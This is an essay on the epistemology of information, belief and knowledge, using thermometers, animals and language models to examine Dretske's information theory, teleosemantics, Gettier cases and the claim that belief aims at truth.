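# Knowing and transmitting information: when a system can be said to believe or know

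## The question and the terms it needs

A thermometer registers the temperature of a room, but almost nobody thinks it believes anything about the temperature. How registering a fact differs from believing or knowing it is a standing question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. The question has become more important in practice since large numbers of people began asking questions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

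A thermometer with a small loudspeaker says "It is 21 degrees" when someone presses a button. A person in the same room, when asked, says the same thing. Suppose both are right, and have been right equally often over the years. What does the person have that the device lacks?

A person who reports the temperature understands the sentence, takes off a jumper because of it, can explain how she found out, and will withdraw the claim if she learns that she was standing next to a radiator. A thermometer does none of this. But it isn't obvious which of these differences matter, and several of them are less clear for a chatbot, which will give a reason when asked and will often retract an answer when challenged. Listing what a thermometer can't do therefore won't settle whether a chatbot believes or knows anything.

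### Three questions

When something produces the sentence "It is 21 degrees", one can ask whether it carries the information that it is 21 degrees, whether it believes this, and whether it knows this. People confuse these questions, partly because the answer to all three is yes for a healthy adult looking at a working thermometer.

Carrying information, believing and knowing are distinct. On roughly the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so when, given background conditions, the state's occurrence guarantees it. Weaker accounts require only that the state make it more probable. The height of a mercury column and the rings of a tree carry information in this sense, though neither involves a mind. Belief doesn't require such a link. A man who remembers yesterday's forecast may believe that it is 21 degrees when it is really 15, but he can't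 carry the information that it is 21 degrees, because it isn't. Someone who picks the figure 21 at random and insists on it may be right without knowing the temperature.

Whether people may rely on a system's output is a separate question from whether the system believes or knows anything. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses AlphaFold 2, a program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Given its record, Beisbart finds it fair to say that we are justified in believing its next prediction to be true or nearly so. This claim is about us, and it would hold even if AlphaFold 2 had no more beliefs than a thermometer, whose readings we also trust. Beisbart treats AI chiefly as an object of knowledge and a tool for getting it, but leaves open the possibility that AI becomes a knower itself. A good track record is a reason to use the tool,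 but by itself it is little evidence about whether the tool could be a knower.

### Propositions, attitudes and belief

A proposition is the content a sentence expresses, as opposed to its words. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different stances towards a single proposition. One person hopes that it is 21 degrees outside, another doubts it, and a third merely supposes it in order to work out a heating bill. Philosophers call these stances propositional attitudes. Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true.

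Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than people do in everyday English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that believing something in this sense takes no active reflection and implies no uncertainty. Most people believe that they have heads, though they seldom think about it. A belief can go unused for years, so a system can believe something even when nothing happening in it at the moment concerns the matter.

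Belief also differs from desire in its success conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the person wants it. If a room is cold, someone who believes it is 21 degrees is mistaken, but someone who only wants it to be 21 degrees is not.

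The talking thermometer's sentence expresses a proposition, at least to anyone who speaks English. Whether the thermometer has any attitude toward that proposition depends partly on what one thinks an attitude is. Many philosophers hold that a believer must have an inner representation of the proposition, ready for use in reasoning and planning. Others hold that belief depends on the whole pattern of what the believer does and would do, and treat the inner machinery as incidental. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature assumed that thermostats and chess computers had beliefs only on a strongly pattern-based view, or only in a borrowed sense. Language models might count as believers under a wider range of theories if their inner representations are rich enough.

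### Knowledge as justified true belief

The account of knowledge that most discussions start from has three conditions. A person S knows that p if and only if

- p is true,
- S believes that p, and
- S is justified in believing that p.

The truth condition is the least controversial. Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 presidential election, so nobody knew that she would win it, even if many people said afterwards that they had "known" it.

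Justification is meant to rule out beliefs that are true only by luck. If a man flips a coin and is confident for no reason that it will land tails, he doesn't know it will, even if it does. Philosophers disagree over what justification is. Some tie it to the evidence available from the believer's point of view, while reliabilists ask whether the process that produced the belief usually yields true beliefs. This disagreement matters a good deal for machines, because a thermometer has no real point of view but can be very reliable.

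Not everyone accepts that knowledge requires belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes a case Colin Radford published in 1966. Albert takes a quiz on English history, thinks he is guessing, and answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets this and most of the other questions right because he once learned the dates and hasn't forgotten them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it, and a later study found that many ordinary speakers react to such cases as he did. One reply is that Albert believes it tacitly. Another is that he doesn't know it, because he has no good reason, from his own perspective, to trust his answer. If Radford is right, showing that a machine has no beliefs would not by itself show that it has no knowledge. But the case gives little support to the claim that the thermometer knows anything, because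 Albert has beliefs about nearly everything else.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the attackers of this three-part account were the first to spell it out, in the twentieth century, though philosophers often call it traditional. The most famous attack is Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). In its example, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realise it. His conclusion was true, and he believed it on strong evidence, but he didn't know it, because the coins in his own pocket made it true and he had never counted them.

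The argument assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification carries over when the person deduces one thing from another. Few philosophers want to give up either assumption.

Adding a condition that the belief must not rest on a false step, such as Smith's belief that Jones would get the job, does not solve the problem. Suppose that James sees what looks like a dog in a field. It is a robot, but a real dog is lying hidden a few feet away. His belief that there is a dog in the field is true and reasonable, and arguably he formed it just by looking, with no inference that could contain a false step. Philosophers have since proposed many further conditions, and none has won general acceptance. In all these cases, the belief is not properly connected to the fact that makes it true. The same can happen with a thermometer stuck at 21 degrees. On a day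 when the room happens to be at 21, anyone who reads it gets a true and reasonable belief from an instrument that carries no information about the temperature.

### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the network computes for each token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next:

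P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability. To write a whole answer, the software picks a probable token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. During each run, the network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list over many layers, using the other tokens as context at each layer. These intermediate numbers are the internal activations. They change with every input, while the weights ordinarily stay fixed after training. If a model has anything like a standing belief about Paris, it is probably stored in the weights, and the model would use it through the activations.

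*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions on existing text, often trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. If it is given the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet, it tends to continue the pamphlet. Post-training adjusts the weights further, first on examples of good responses and then with rewards for answers that people prefer or that are correct. Developers can also connect the finished model to tools such as a search engine or a database. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the network processes. An assistant that can query a thermometer in this way can report the temperature of a room.

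Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue that language models can't believe anything because they are trained to predict tokens and therefore do nothing else. This argument overlooks post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. They have a point, but it only removes an argument against belief and doesn't show that a language model has beliefs.

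### What "the model knows" can mean

People who work on language models often say things like "the model knows that Paris is in France." This can mean at least three things, and each requires different evidence.

On the weakest reading, a model knows a fact if the fact can be recovered from it. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) adopts a definition of this kind, on which a model has mastered a piece of knowledge if it can correctly fill in the crucial missing part of a record of it, such as "The president of the United States in 2024 is __". People sometimes use "know" in a similarly weak sense. If someone asks how many students in a class know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Some philosophers accept this as a lightweight sense of "know", while others dismiss it as loose speech.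 But even the lightweight sense assumes that the students believe their answer. The survey's definition doesn't require belief, so a searchable atlas would meet it.

On a stronger reading, the model acts on the fact. Information can be present in a system without affecting what the system does. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, can often detect whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, so the activations contain this information. When researchers erased it, the model got worse at choosing the right form of the verb, which is strong evidence that the model had been using it. The corresponding test for Paris would be whether the fact affects other outputs, such as advice about which phrasebook to pack, and whether changing the relevant internal state to place Paris in Italy would change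 that advice to match.

The strongest of these readings is that the model believes that Paris is in France, meaning that it holds this to be true. Theories of belief differ on what this requires beyond using the information. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which restates five philosophical definitions of knowledge for language models, defines a strict kind of belief that requires a system to also believe everything that follows logically from the proposition and nothing inconsistent with it. This standard is too high, since no human meets it. For example, nobody believes all the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic.

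Fiction shows why using a claim may not amount to holding it true. If asked for a story in which Paris is in Italy, a chatbot will write one in which the waiters speak Italian. A novelist can write the same story while believing that Paris is in France, because she is pretending. The "holds it true" reading raises the question of whether anything in the model plays the role of her belief. A high score on a geography test doesn't answer this, because the test measures only what people can recover from the model.

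Whether a system has experiences is a separate question. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, although in one survey 67 per cent of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Most theories of belief can set the question aside, because they define belief by what it represents or what it leads to. The philosopher Declan Smithies, however, argues that believing something means feeling conviction about it or being disposed to feel it. If he is right, a system without feelings has no beliefs, no matter how it behaves.

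### Cases for comparison

The arguments in this field lean on a small stock of examples:

- A thermometer, which registers the temperature and does nothing about it.
- A thermostat, which turns on the heating when its reading falls too low, and to which some philosophers have been willing to grant a belief or two.
- A parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red.
- A man with a thermometer implanted in his head, who finds himself with accurate thoughts about the temperature and has no idea where they come from.
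- A base language model, fresh from pre-training, which continues whatever text it receives.
- An assistant with tools, which has been through post-training and can look things up before it answers.

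## Carrying information and being able to be wrong

A thermometer carries information about the temperature, and sometimes its reading is wrong. But on the best-known philosophical definition, information can't be false, so a theory of information can't by itself explain what makes a reading wrong. Philosophers have tried to explain this by adding learning to the theory, and later biological function. Both are relevant to language models, whose inner states also result from a long process of correction.

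### Shannon's measure

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, worked out how to measure the amount of information a signal carries. An engineer building a telegraph line has to make it reproduce at one end whichever message the sender chooses at the other, so the measure depends on how many messages the sender could have chosen and how likely each of them was. Shannon calls the meaning of the messages irrelevant to this engineering problem. Weaver explains in his introduction to the theory that a message full of meaning can contain exactly the same amount of information as pure nonsense.

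When there are M equally likely possibilities, finding out which one holds gives log₂ M bits. A coin toss gives 1 bit and the roll of a die about 2.6. When some possibilities are more likely than others, the average is −Σ p log₂ p bits, which Shannon calls the entropy of the source and writes as H.

Real lines are noisy. Shannon's example is a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. It would be a mistake to subtract the ten errors and call the rate 990 bits per second, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits to distrust. If the noise were total, half the digits would still arrive correct by chance, but the receiver could do just as well by tossing a coin. Shannon therefore subtracts the uncertainty about the message that remains once the signal has arrived, which he calls the equivocation:

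rate = H(message) − H(message | signal)

In his example the equivocation is 81 bits per second, so the line transmits 919.

The same formula works for a thermometer. Suppose that it divides the temperatures a room might have into eight bands, each equally likely before anyone looks. If it never errs, each reading transmits log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Now suppose that it shows the right band 98 per cent of the time, and that its errors fall evenly over the other seven. Each wrong band then has a probability of 0.02/7, or about 0.3 per cent, and the equivocation is

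−[0.98 log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 log₂ (0.02/7)] ≈ 0.20 bits

The thermometer transmits about 2.80 bits per reading.

If a prankster shuffles the labels on the display so that no band keeps its own, the readings become false more than 99 per cent of the time. But the thermometer still transmits 2.80 bits, because anyone who knows how the labels were shuffled can work out the temperature just as well as before. Shannon's measure depends on how closely the readings follow the temperature, not on whether they are true.

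### Dretske's definition

Dretske wanted a theory of what a signal carries as well as how much. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, points out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, but that there is no average of the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. He kept Shannon's idea that information depends on regular connections between things, and used it to define the content of a single signal. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

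P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal has to settle a question that was open without it. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left if, given the reading, the probability that there is some left is 1.

The connection must also be more than a coincidence. If two rooms happen to be at the same temperature, the thermometer in one carries no information about the other, because its reading would have stayed the same if the other room had cooled.

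By this standard, the eight-band thermometer carries no facts about which band the temperature is in, even though it transmits 2.80 of a possible 3 bits. When it shows band 4, the probability that it is right is 0.98, so the reading doesn't carry the information that the temperature is in band 4. The reading doesn't carry anything weaker either, such as that the temperature is above band 1, because the temperature could still be in any of the eight bands. If the thermometer's errors reached only the neighbouring bands, a reading of 4 would carry the information that the temperature was in bands 3 to 5.

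Dretske was this strict partly because he wanted information to be something that people can learn from. Nobody can know that a ball is red just from the fact that it was drawn from a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones. A lower threshold would also allow a signal to carry the information that a thing is F and the information that it is G without carrying the information that it is both, because the joint probability might fall below the threshold.

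He also wanted information to pass intact along a chain, a requirement he called the xerox principle. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. The sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries the information that someone is pressing the button. The principle would fail if a probability of 0.9 were enough for carrying information, since two links of 0.91 each may leave a probability of only about 0.83 from end to end. In a chain of 35 devices that each copy correctly 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them copy correctly is below one half.

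Dretske argues that an instrument can guarantee what it indicates even though a spring may weaken or a wire may corrode, because talk of information always takes some conditions as fixed. People likewise call a pocket empty without counting the dust in it. He calls these fixed conditions the channel conditions, and admits that what may count as one is partly a practical matter. This doesn't help the eight-band thermometer, because a fault that turns up one time in fifty is not remote enough for its owner to ignore. In the same way, Dretske says, you can't see that it is Jimmy coming through the door if it might be his twin brother, even if the brother rarely comes home this early.

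On the weaker accounts, a signal carries the information that something is true if it makes that thing more probable. A reading of band 4 therefore carries the information that the temperature is in band 4, since it raises the probability from 0.125 to 0.98. But unless these accounts also require the temperature to be in band 4, the thermometer will carry this "information" on some days when it is false.

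### From information to belief

Dretske thought that even thermometers and radios have a trace of what is distinctive about minds, because their states are about one condition and not about others that happen to accompany it. But believing that p requires much more than carrying the information that p.

People can have false beliefs, like the man who remembered yesterday's forecast, but Dretske says that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. A signal also carries whatever follows by logic or natural law from the information it carries. If it carries the information that there is water in a glass, it also carries the information that there are oxygen atoms in the glass, because water contains oxygen. But a child can believe that there is water in the glass without having any beliefs about oxygen.

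Dretske also distinguishes two ways a system can hold information. A photograph of an apple carries the information that the object is an apple along with details of its colour, its size and the bowl it lies in, while the sentence "That is an apple" carries only the first piece of information. Dretske calls the photograph's coding analog and the sentence's digital, and he holds that recognition begins only once a system has discarded the excess information. Someone who glances round a well-lit room may see all 28 people in it without believing that there are 28, because she hasn't counted them. A program that recognises the letter A has to ignore the letter's size, slant and colour and produce the same internal structure every time. If it only passed on what it received, it would be what Dretske calls "merely a sophisticated transducer", a device that turns one kind of signal into another.

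This can't be enough for belief, because the eight-band thermometer also loses some detail and may show the same band for 20.6 and 21.3 degrees. Dretske also requires the structure to have acquired a certain role through learning, and he compares this to a map. A patch of blue ink on a map means that there is water at a certain place, even if the mapmaker made a mistake and there is none, because people have given blue ink the job of carrying that information. Nobody assigns jobs to structures in a child's brain, but teaching can have a similar effect. Adults show a child birds and other things, and correct her, until a structure in her brain responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same structure has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and Dretske counts this as a false belief.

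Teaching also explains why the child's concept is of water and not of oxygen, although everything her teachers called water contained oxygen. If she is tested with rust or air, which also contain oxygen, she won't call them water, so she has not learned to respond to oxygen.

The problem with this account is that it needs a sharp line between the learning period and what comes after. During the lessons, the structure has to carry the information that there is a bird, which means that it must never occur without one. Afterwards it may occur when there is an aeroplane, and this counts as a mistake. But if an aeroplane had flown over during the lessons, the child might well have said "bird" then too. In that case the structure guaranteed at most that there was a bird or an aeroplane, so she made no mistake when she later called an aeroplane a bird.

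Dretske could treat the absence of aeroplanes as a channel condition. He would then have to say why the absence of birds isn't one too, without relying on the fact that the structure is about birds, since that is what he is trying to explain. Slater concludes in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. This seems right, because learners make mistakes while they learn, and teaching works by correcting them.

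### Functions

Dretske's later work, and that of the philosopher Ruth Millikan, begins from the fact that a thing can have a function without performing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a diseased pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it secretes none. On the usual version of this view, a thing's function is what earlier things of its type did that led natural selection, or a similar process, to preserve them. Hearts make a thumping sound as well as pump blood, but only pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is a heart's function. As Millikan stresses, a function in this sense depends on history and not on present dispositions, so a device may be unable to perform its function.

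Dretske's later theory is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, where "indicating" is his new word for carrying information. Stich summarises how Dretske gets from this to belief. As an invented example, suppose that a state in a rat's brain occurs when a light is on, and that pressing a lever while the light is on brings food. Conditioning links the state to the pressing because the state indicates the light. The state then has the function of indicating the light and also helps control the rat's behaviour, so Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", as Stich puts it. If the state occurs when the light is off, it misrepresents the light as being on.

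This theory allows for error after conditioning ends, but a version of the old problem remains. Conditioning can recruit a state for indicating the light only if the state does indicate it, and on Dretske's strict definition it must do so without exception throughout the conditioning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted whether brains meet this requirement often enough. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

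Millikan's theory doesn't require signals to be perfectly reliable. She looks at whatever uses a signal, which she calls its consumer, and asks what had to be the case for the consumer to benefit from using it. When a beaver splashes its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Many splashes may be false alarms, but diving helped beavers survive when there was danger, so a splash means danger. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, treats monkeys' alarm calls the same way. The monkeys run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. Each call is true when the behaviour it prompts would help them survive, which is when there is a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively.

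### A gauge, a frog and a duplicate

Suppose a fuel gauge sticks at half and the tank runs dry. The reading no longer carries any information about the tank, but it is still wrong, because the gauge's function is to show how full the tank is. Feser (2010) explains Dretske's similar case of a faulty doorbell. When the bell rings by itself, people still count the ringing as meaning that someone has pressed the button, because the bell is there to let them know when someone does. The bell and the gauge both get their functions from the people who make and use them. If people were the only source of functions, a thing could be wrong only relative to what somebody wanted from it, so Dretske and Millikan look to biology for another source.

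A false reading is different from a malfunction. If the tank happens to be half full, the stuck gauge is still broken, but its reading is true. Dretske's best-known biological example may show a false reading without a malfunction. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their waters leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up to their deaths, though nothing inside them has broken. The magnets seem to have misrepresented where the safe water is, but Dretske noted that one could equally say their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

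A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which in a pond is usually a fly, but it will also snap at a pellet. On Millikan's theory, the frog's brain has misrepresented the pellet. Snapping only helped the frog's ancestors when there was food in front of them, so the state that triggers the snap represents food. On Karen Neander's theory, the frog has seen the pellet correctly. She holds that a visual state represents what the visual system evolved to respond to, and a frog's visual system can't respond to nutritional value, so the state represents something small, dark and moving. Her theory still allows for error, as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

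Choosing between these verdicts is hard because both properties contributed to the frog's evolution. Its ancestors got food by detecting small dark things. Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show a problem with Millikan's choice. A mutation gives the kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb takes them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of predators. Yet a kimu may never have seen a predator, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this consequence. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the problem of choosing one content from several candidates has done much to persuade people that the project of explaining content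 in natural terms may be doomed.

All of these theories make content depend on the past. Suppose that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, molecules form an exact duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This duplicate, called Swampman, would walk and talk just as Davidson did. But it has no history of evolution or learning, so its states have no functions. The theories therefore have the strange implication that it has no beliefs. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers in which this implication was the most important reason for not accepting such a theory.

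Supporters can reply that they are trying to discover what content is, and that everyday judgement has no special authority about this. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical nature. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, seeks a middle way in which the duplicate's states can come to have content, but only if the underlying structures persist for the kind of causal reason that gives them a function. Swampman does seem to count against the claim that every belief needs a past, but less so against the claim that a past is one way for a state to get its standard of correctness.

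### What training selects for

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models do have a past of the relevant kind. They go through the main philosophical theories of representation and ask whether a language model's activations meet each theory's conditions. Two of those conditions are that the states carry information about the world and that some process of selection produced them.

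They think that language models easily meet the information condition. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with cats, but cats cause people to write about them, and that writing shapes the model. Othello-GPT provides further evidence. It was trained only on lists of moves in a board game, but a probe could read the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This satisfies an account on which carrying information means raising a probability, but it fails Dretske's for the same reason that the eight-band thermometer did.

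Othello-GPT is also a favourable case because a list of legal moves fixes the position of every piece. Ordinary language models learn from text that is full of lies, jokes and honest mistakes. By the xerox principle, information reaches the end of a chain only if every link carries it. Given a model's states, it may therefore be very likely that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but text from unreliable writers won't often supply the guarantee that Dretske wanted.

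Goldstein and Levinstein compare training with natural selection. Weights that predict well survive training, much as useful traits survive evolution. Evolution works on random mutations, whereas training changes the weights in a chosen direction, but they argue that this difference doesn't matter, because both processes optimise for something and both have normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This seems right, at least for anyone who accepts Dretske's example of the rat, since conditioning doesn't depend on random mutation either. A file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would be like Swampman, but an ordinary copy of the model isn't, because the copy's weights result from the same training.

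But pre-training gives a base model's outputs the function of predicting text, so by that standard they are right when they match the text. Suppose a careless pupil's homework in the training data says "The capital of Australia is Sydney". When the model receives the homework up to "is", training pushes it towards "Sydney". If the model gives "Sydney" a high probability here, its output is false when read as a claim about Australia, but it is what training selected for.

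Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. Some grasp of physics helps a model predict the words of a physics textbook, so training may select for states that track physical facts because tracking them improves the model's predictions. A means to an end can still be a function, as pumping blood is the heart's function even though it is only a means to staying alive.

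It would follow that a single model can contain states with different standards of correctness. Its output has the function of matching the text, while some inner state may have the function of tracking which city is the capital. In the homework case, the inner state could correctly mark Canberra while the output correctly predicted a pupil's mistake. But the argument from training only shows that this is possible. A state that tracked what people usually write about capitals would also help with prediction, and the two kinds of state would agree wherever people write the truth. The frog raises the same problem, because its state could be tracking either food or small dark things. Some training text does separate what is true from what people usually write, such as common misconceptions and the articles that correct them, so a model may well come to track both.

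Post-training changes what the training process selects for. Rewarding a model for answers that pass a check, such as the right solution to a sum, directly favors tracking the truth about sums. But when developers reward answers that people prefer, training favors tracking the truth only as far as people prefer true answers. Ruyant explains in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that developers often do this with a second model, trained to predict how a human would rate a text. A state that tracked the raters' tastes would do well under this kind of training whether or not those tastes were well informed.

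Ruyant concludes that language models directly represent a class of appropriate pieces of language, which their makers define, rather than the world. He reasons that a model is something like a city map, because what it represents depends on the norms for using it. His claim is about the whole model as a tool, so it could be true even if some of the model's inner states had the function of tracking where Canberra is. The two views agree that the outputs of pre-training have to match text before anything else.

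### Wrong, but mistaken?

If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that some states in a language model have the function of tracking the world, then those states can be wrong, and whether they are wrong doesn't depend on how anyone interprets them. But this may also be true of the magnets in the bacteria. Goldstein and Levinstein say that robot vacuum cleaners may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them to a higher degree. They treat whether language models have beliefs as a further question, and leave it open.

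A function supplies only a modest standard. Saying in this sense that a gland is supposed to secrete melatonin describes how glands of that type came to exist and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. A gland that fails to secrete melatonin isn't mistaken about anything. The stuck fuel gauge is a little closer to being mistaken, because its reading has the false content that the tank is half full. But having a false content isn't the same as taking something to be true. A driver who knows that her tank is empty makes no mistake when she supposes that it is half full to work out how far she could have gone, even though the content of her supposition is false.

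Dretske's requirement that a belief help to steer behaviour partly distinguishes beliefs from other states that can be wrong. Someone who merely supposes that she has half a tank will still stop for petrol, while someone who believes it may drive past the petrol station. But a reading can steer a machine too. A self-driving car connected to a fuel gauge stuck at half would also drive past the station. When the car ran out of petrol, the gauge would still read half, and nothing in the car would discard that reading unless the engineers had provided for it. A driver who had trusted the gauge would realise that she had been wrong about the petrol and stop trusting it. If being ready to give up a falsehood is part of believing, then a state can be wrong by the standard of its function without being a belief.

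## Belief and the norm of truth

The driver who merely supposed that her tank was half full made no mistake, but she would have made one if she had believed it. Many philosophers try to describe this difference by saying that belief aims at truth.

The phrase "beliefs aim at truth" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams's *Deciding to believe* (1970). *Believing Against the Evidence* quotes him as offering it only as a rough summary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists three things he had in mind: people assess beliefs as true or false, to believe that p is to believe that p is true, and saying "I believe that p" is normally a qualified way of claiming that p. G. E. Moore had noticed an odd result of the third. "I believe that it is raining, but it is not raining" could easily be true of someone, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. People can sensibly say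 "I am assuming that it is raining, but it is not."

Williams used the idea to argue that nobody can believe something just by deciding to. If I could, I could do it whether or not the thing was true, and I would know this. I could then hardly regard the resulting state as my view of how things are. If someone who sees that it is raining is offered a large reward for believing that it is sunny, she has a reason to want the belief, but the reward doesn't help her form it.

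Part of the slogan that belief aims at truth is trivial. Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, calls it a truism that believing something is believing it to be true. Hoping that p is likewise hoping that p is true, so the truism doesn't distinguish belief from hope. Philosophers since Williams have mostly taken the slogan as a more substantial claim, either that the believer intends to believe only truths, that mechanisms which track the truth regulate her beliefs, or that a belief is correct if and only if it is true.

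### One proposition, four attitudes

Anna, at a bus stop late at night, could have different attitudes to the proposition that the last bus has gone. She may believe it because the timetable lists that bus for 11.40 and it is now 11.50. She may suppose it in order to work out what a taxi would cost. She may guess it because a friend has bet her that she can't say whether the bus has gone. Or she may imagine it while making up a ghost story.

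If the bus is only running late, her belief is mistaken and her guess is wrong, but nothing is wrong with her supposition or her ghost story. The attitudes also differ in how much choice she has. She can suppose or imagine that the bus has gone whenever she likes, and she can decide when to stop thinking and guess, but she can't decide to believe that it has gone. When the bus comes round the corner, her belief disappears without any effort, while she can continue the ghost story for as long as she enjoys it.

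An account of the aim of belief therefore has to explain why falsehood counts against a belief but not against a supposition. It also has to distinguish beliefs from guesses, which is harder because both are wrong if false.

### Intending to believe the truth

Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen takes the aim of belief literally. On his account, to believe something is to accept it with the purpose of getting its truth or falsity right. He compares believing to concealing, since a person conceals something only if she intends others not to find it. When Anna supposes something to work out the taxi fare, she doesn't have the purpose of getting its truth or falsity right, so the account distinguishes her supposition from her belief.

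But most beliefs don't come about this way. If a dog barks behind Anna, she will believe there is a dog there without having set out to settle anything. Steglich-Petersen accepts this, but says such states still count as beliefs because they would to some degree serve the purpose of someone who did intend to get the matter right. This makes most beliefs a secondary kind, which is an odd result for a theory of what belief is.

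David Owens objects that the account fits guessing better than believing. A guesser intends to guess truly, but she can weigh this goal against others. If a bookmaker pays ten times as much for a correct guess about an outsider, it may make sense to guess that the outsider will win, but the payout is no reason to believe it. Steglich-Petersen replies that people do weigh the aim of belief against other aims. Owens also points out that a guesser chooses when to guess. Nishi Shah and David Velleman reply that guessing is an act and believing is a state, so one would expect a difference in control. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't explain why the bookmaker's payout has no bearing on what to believe.

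People also form beliefs they would rather not have. Someone who doesn't want to know how a film ends, but overhears the ending on a train, comes to believe it at once. Thomas Kelly argues against explaining belief by the believer's goals, because evidence gives people reason to believe things they don't care about or would rather not know. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because the person on the train has the opposite of the intention that is supposed to make her state a belief.

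### Mechanisms that track truth

Velleman thinks the aim sometimes belongs to the person, as when a juror weighs the evidence, but often belongs to cognitive systems that form and revise beliefs more or less automatically. These systems tend to keep beliefs true, and a state counts as a belief because they regulate it. On this view, the listener believes the overheard ending, whatever they wanted. Anna's ghost story isn't a belief, because the arrival of the bus doesn't change it. Her guess isn't one either, because she can make it on a whim.

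Wishful thinking is a problem for this account. A father may believe that his son is innocent because he can't bear the alternative. If belief requires mechanisms strict enough to exclude the influence of wishes, he doesn't really believe it, which seems false. If looser mechanisms are enough, the account doesn't explain why wishes seem irrelevant once someone explicitly asks what to believe. The father can't reason, "It would comfort me if he were innocent, so he is." When people consider whether to believe that p, they end up considering whether p is true, which Shah calls transparency. In their joint work, Shah and Velleman respond with a loose mechanism that operates in all belief and a norm that takes effect when people deliberate.

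Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, offers another way to allow for wishful beliefs. On her view, anyone who believes that p must have the capacity to rationally revise that belief in response to evidence about p. But people can have a capacity without exercising it, just as a swimmer tied to a pier still has the ability to swim. Flores says that distraction, social pressure or a strong wish can mask the capacity. The father may be able to follow the evidence against his son but fail to do so because the conclusion would be too painful.

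Clinical delusions are a harder case, because patients often hold on to them despite overwhelming evidence. Flores points out that patients work hard to avoid such evidence, which would be pointless if it couldn't change their minds. She gives more weight to the fairly frequent success of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients respond to evidence against their delusions. Her view needs such independent support, because otherwise anyone could call any stubborn state a belief and attribute its stubbornness to a mask.

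Imaginings fail her test. Someone marking essays in her flat may imagine that she is on a tropical beach, while her senses give her conclusive evidence that she isn't. Nothing masks her ability to use this evidence, since she has no doubt about where she is. She keeps imagining the beach anyway, so her imagining isn't a belief.

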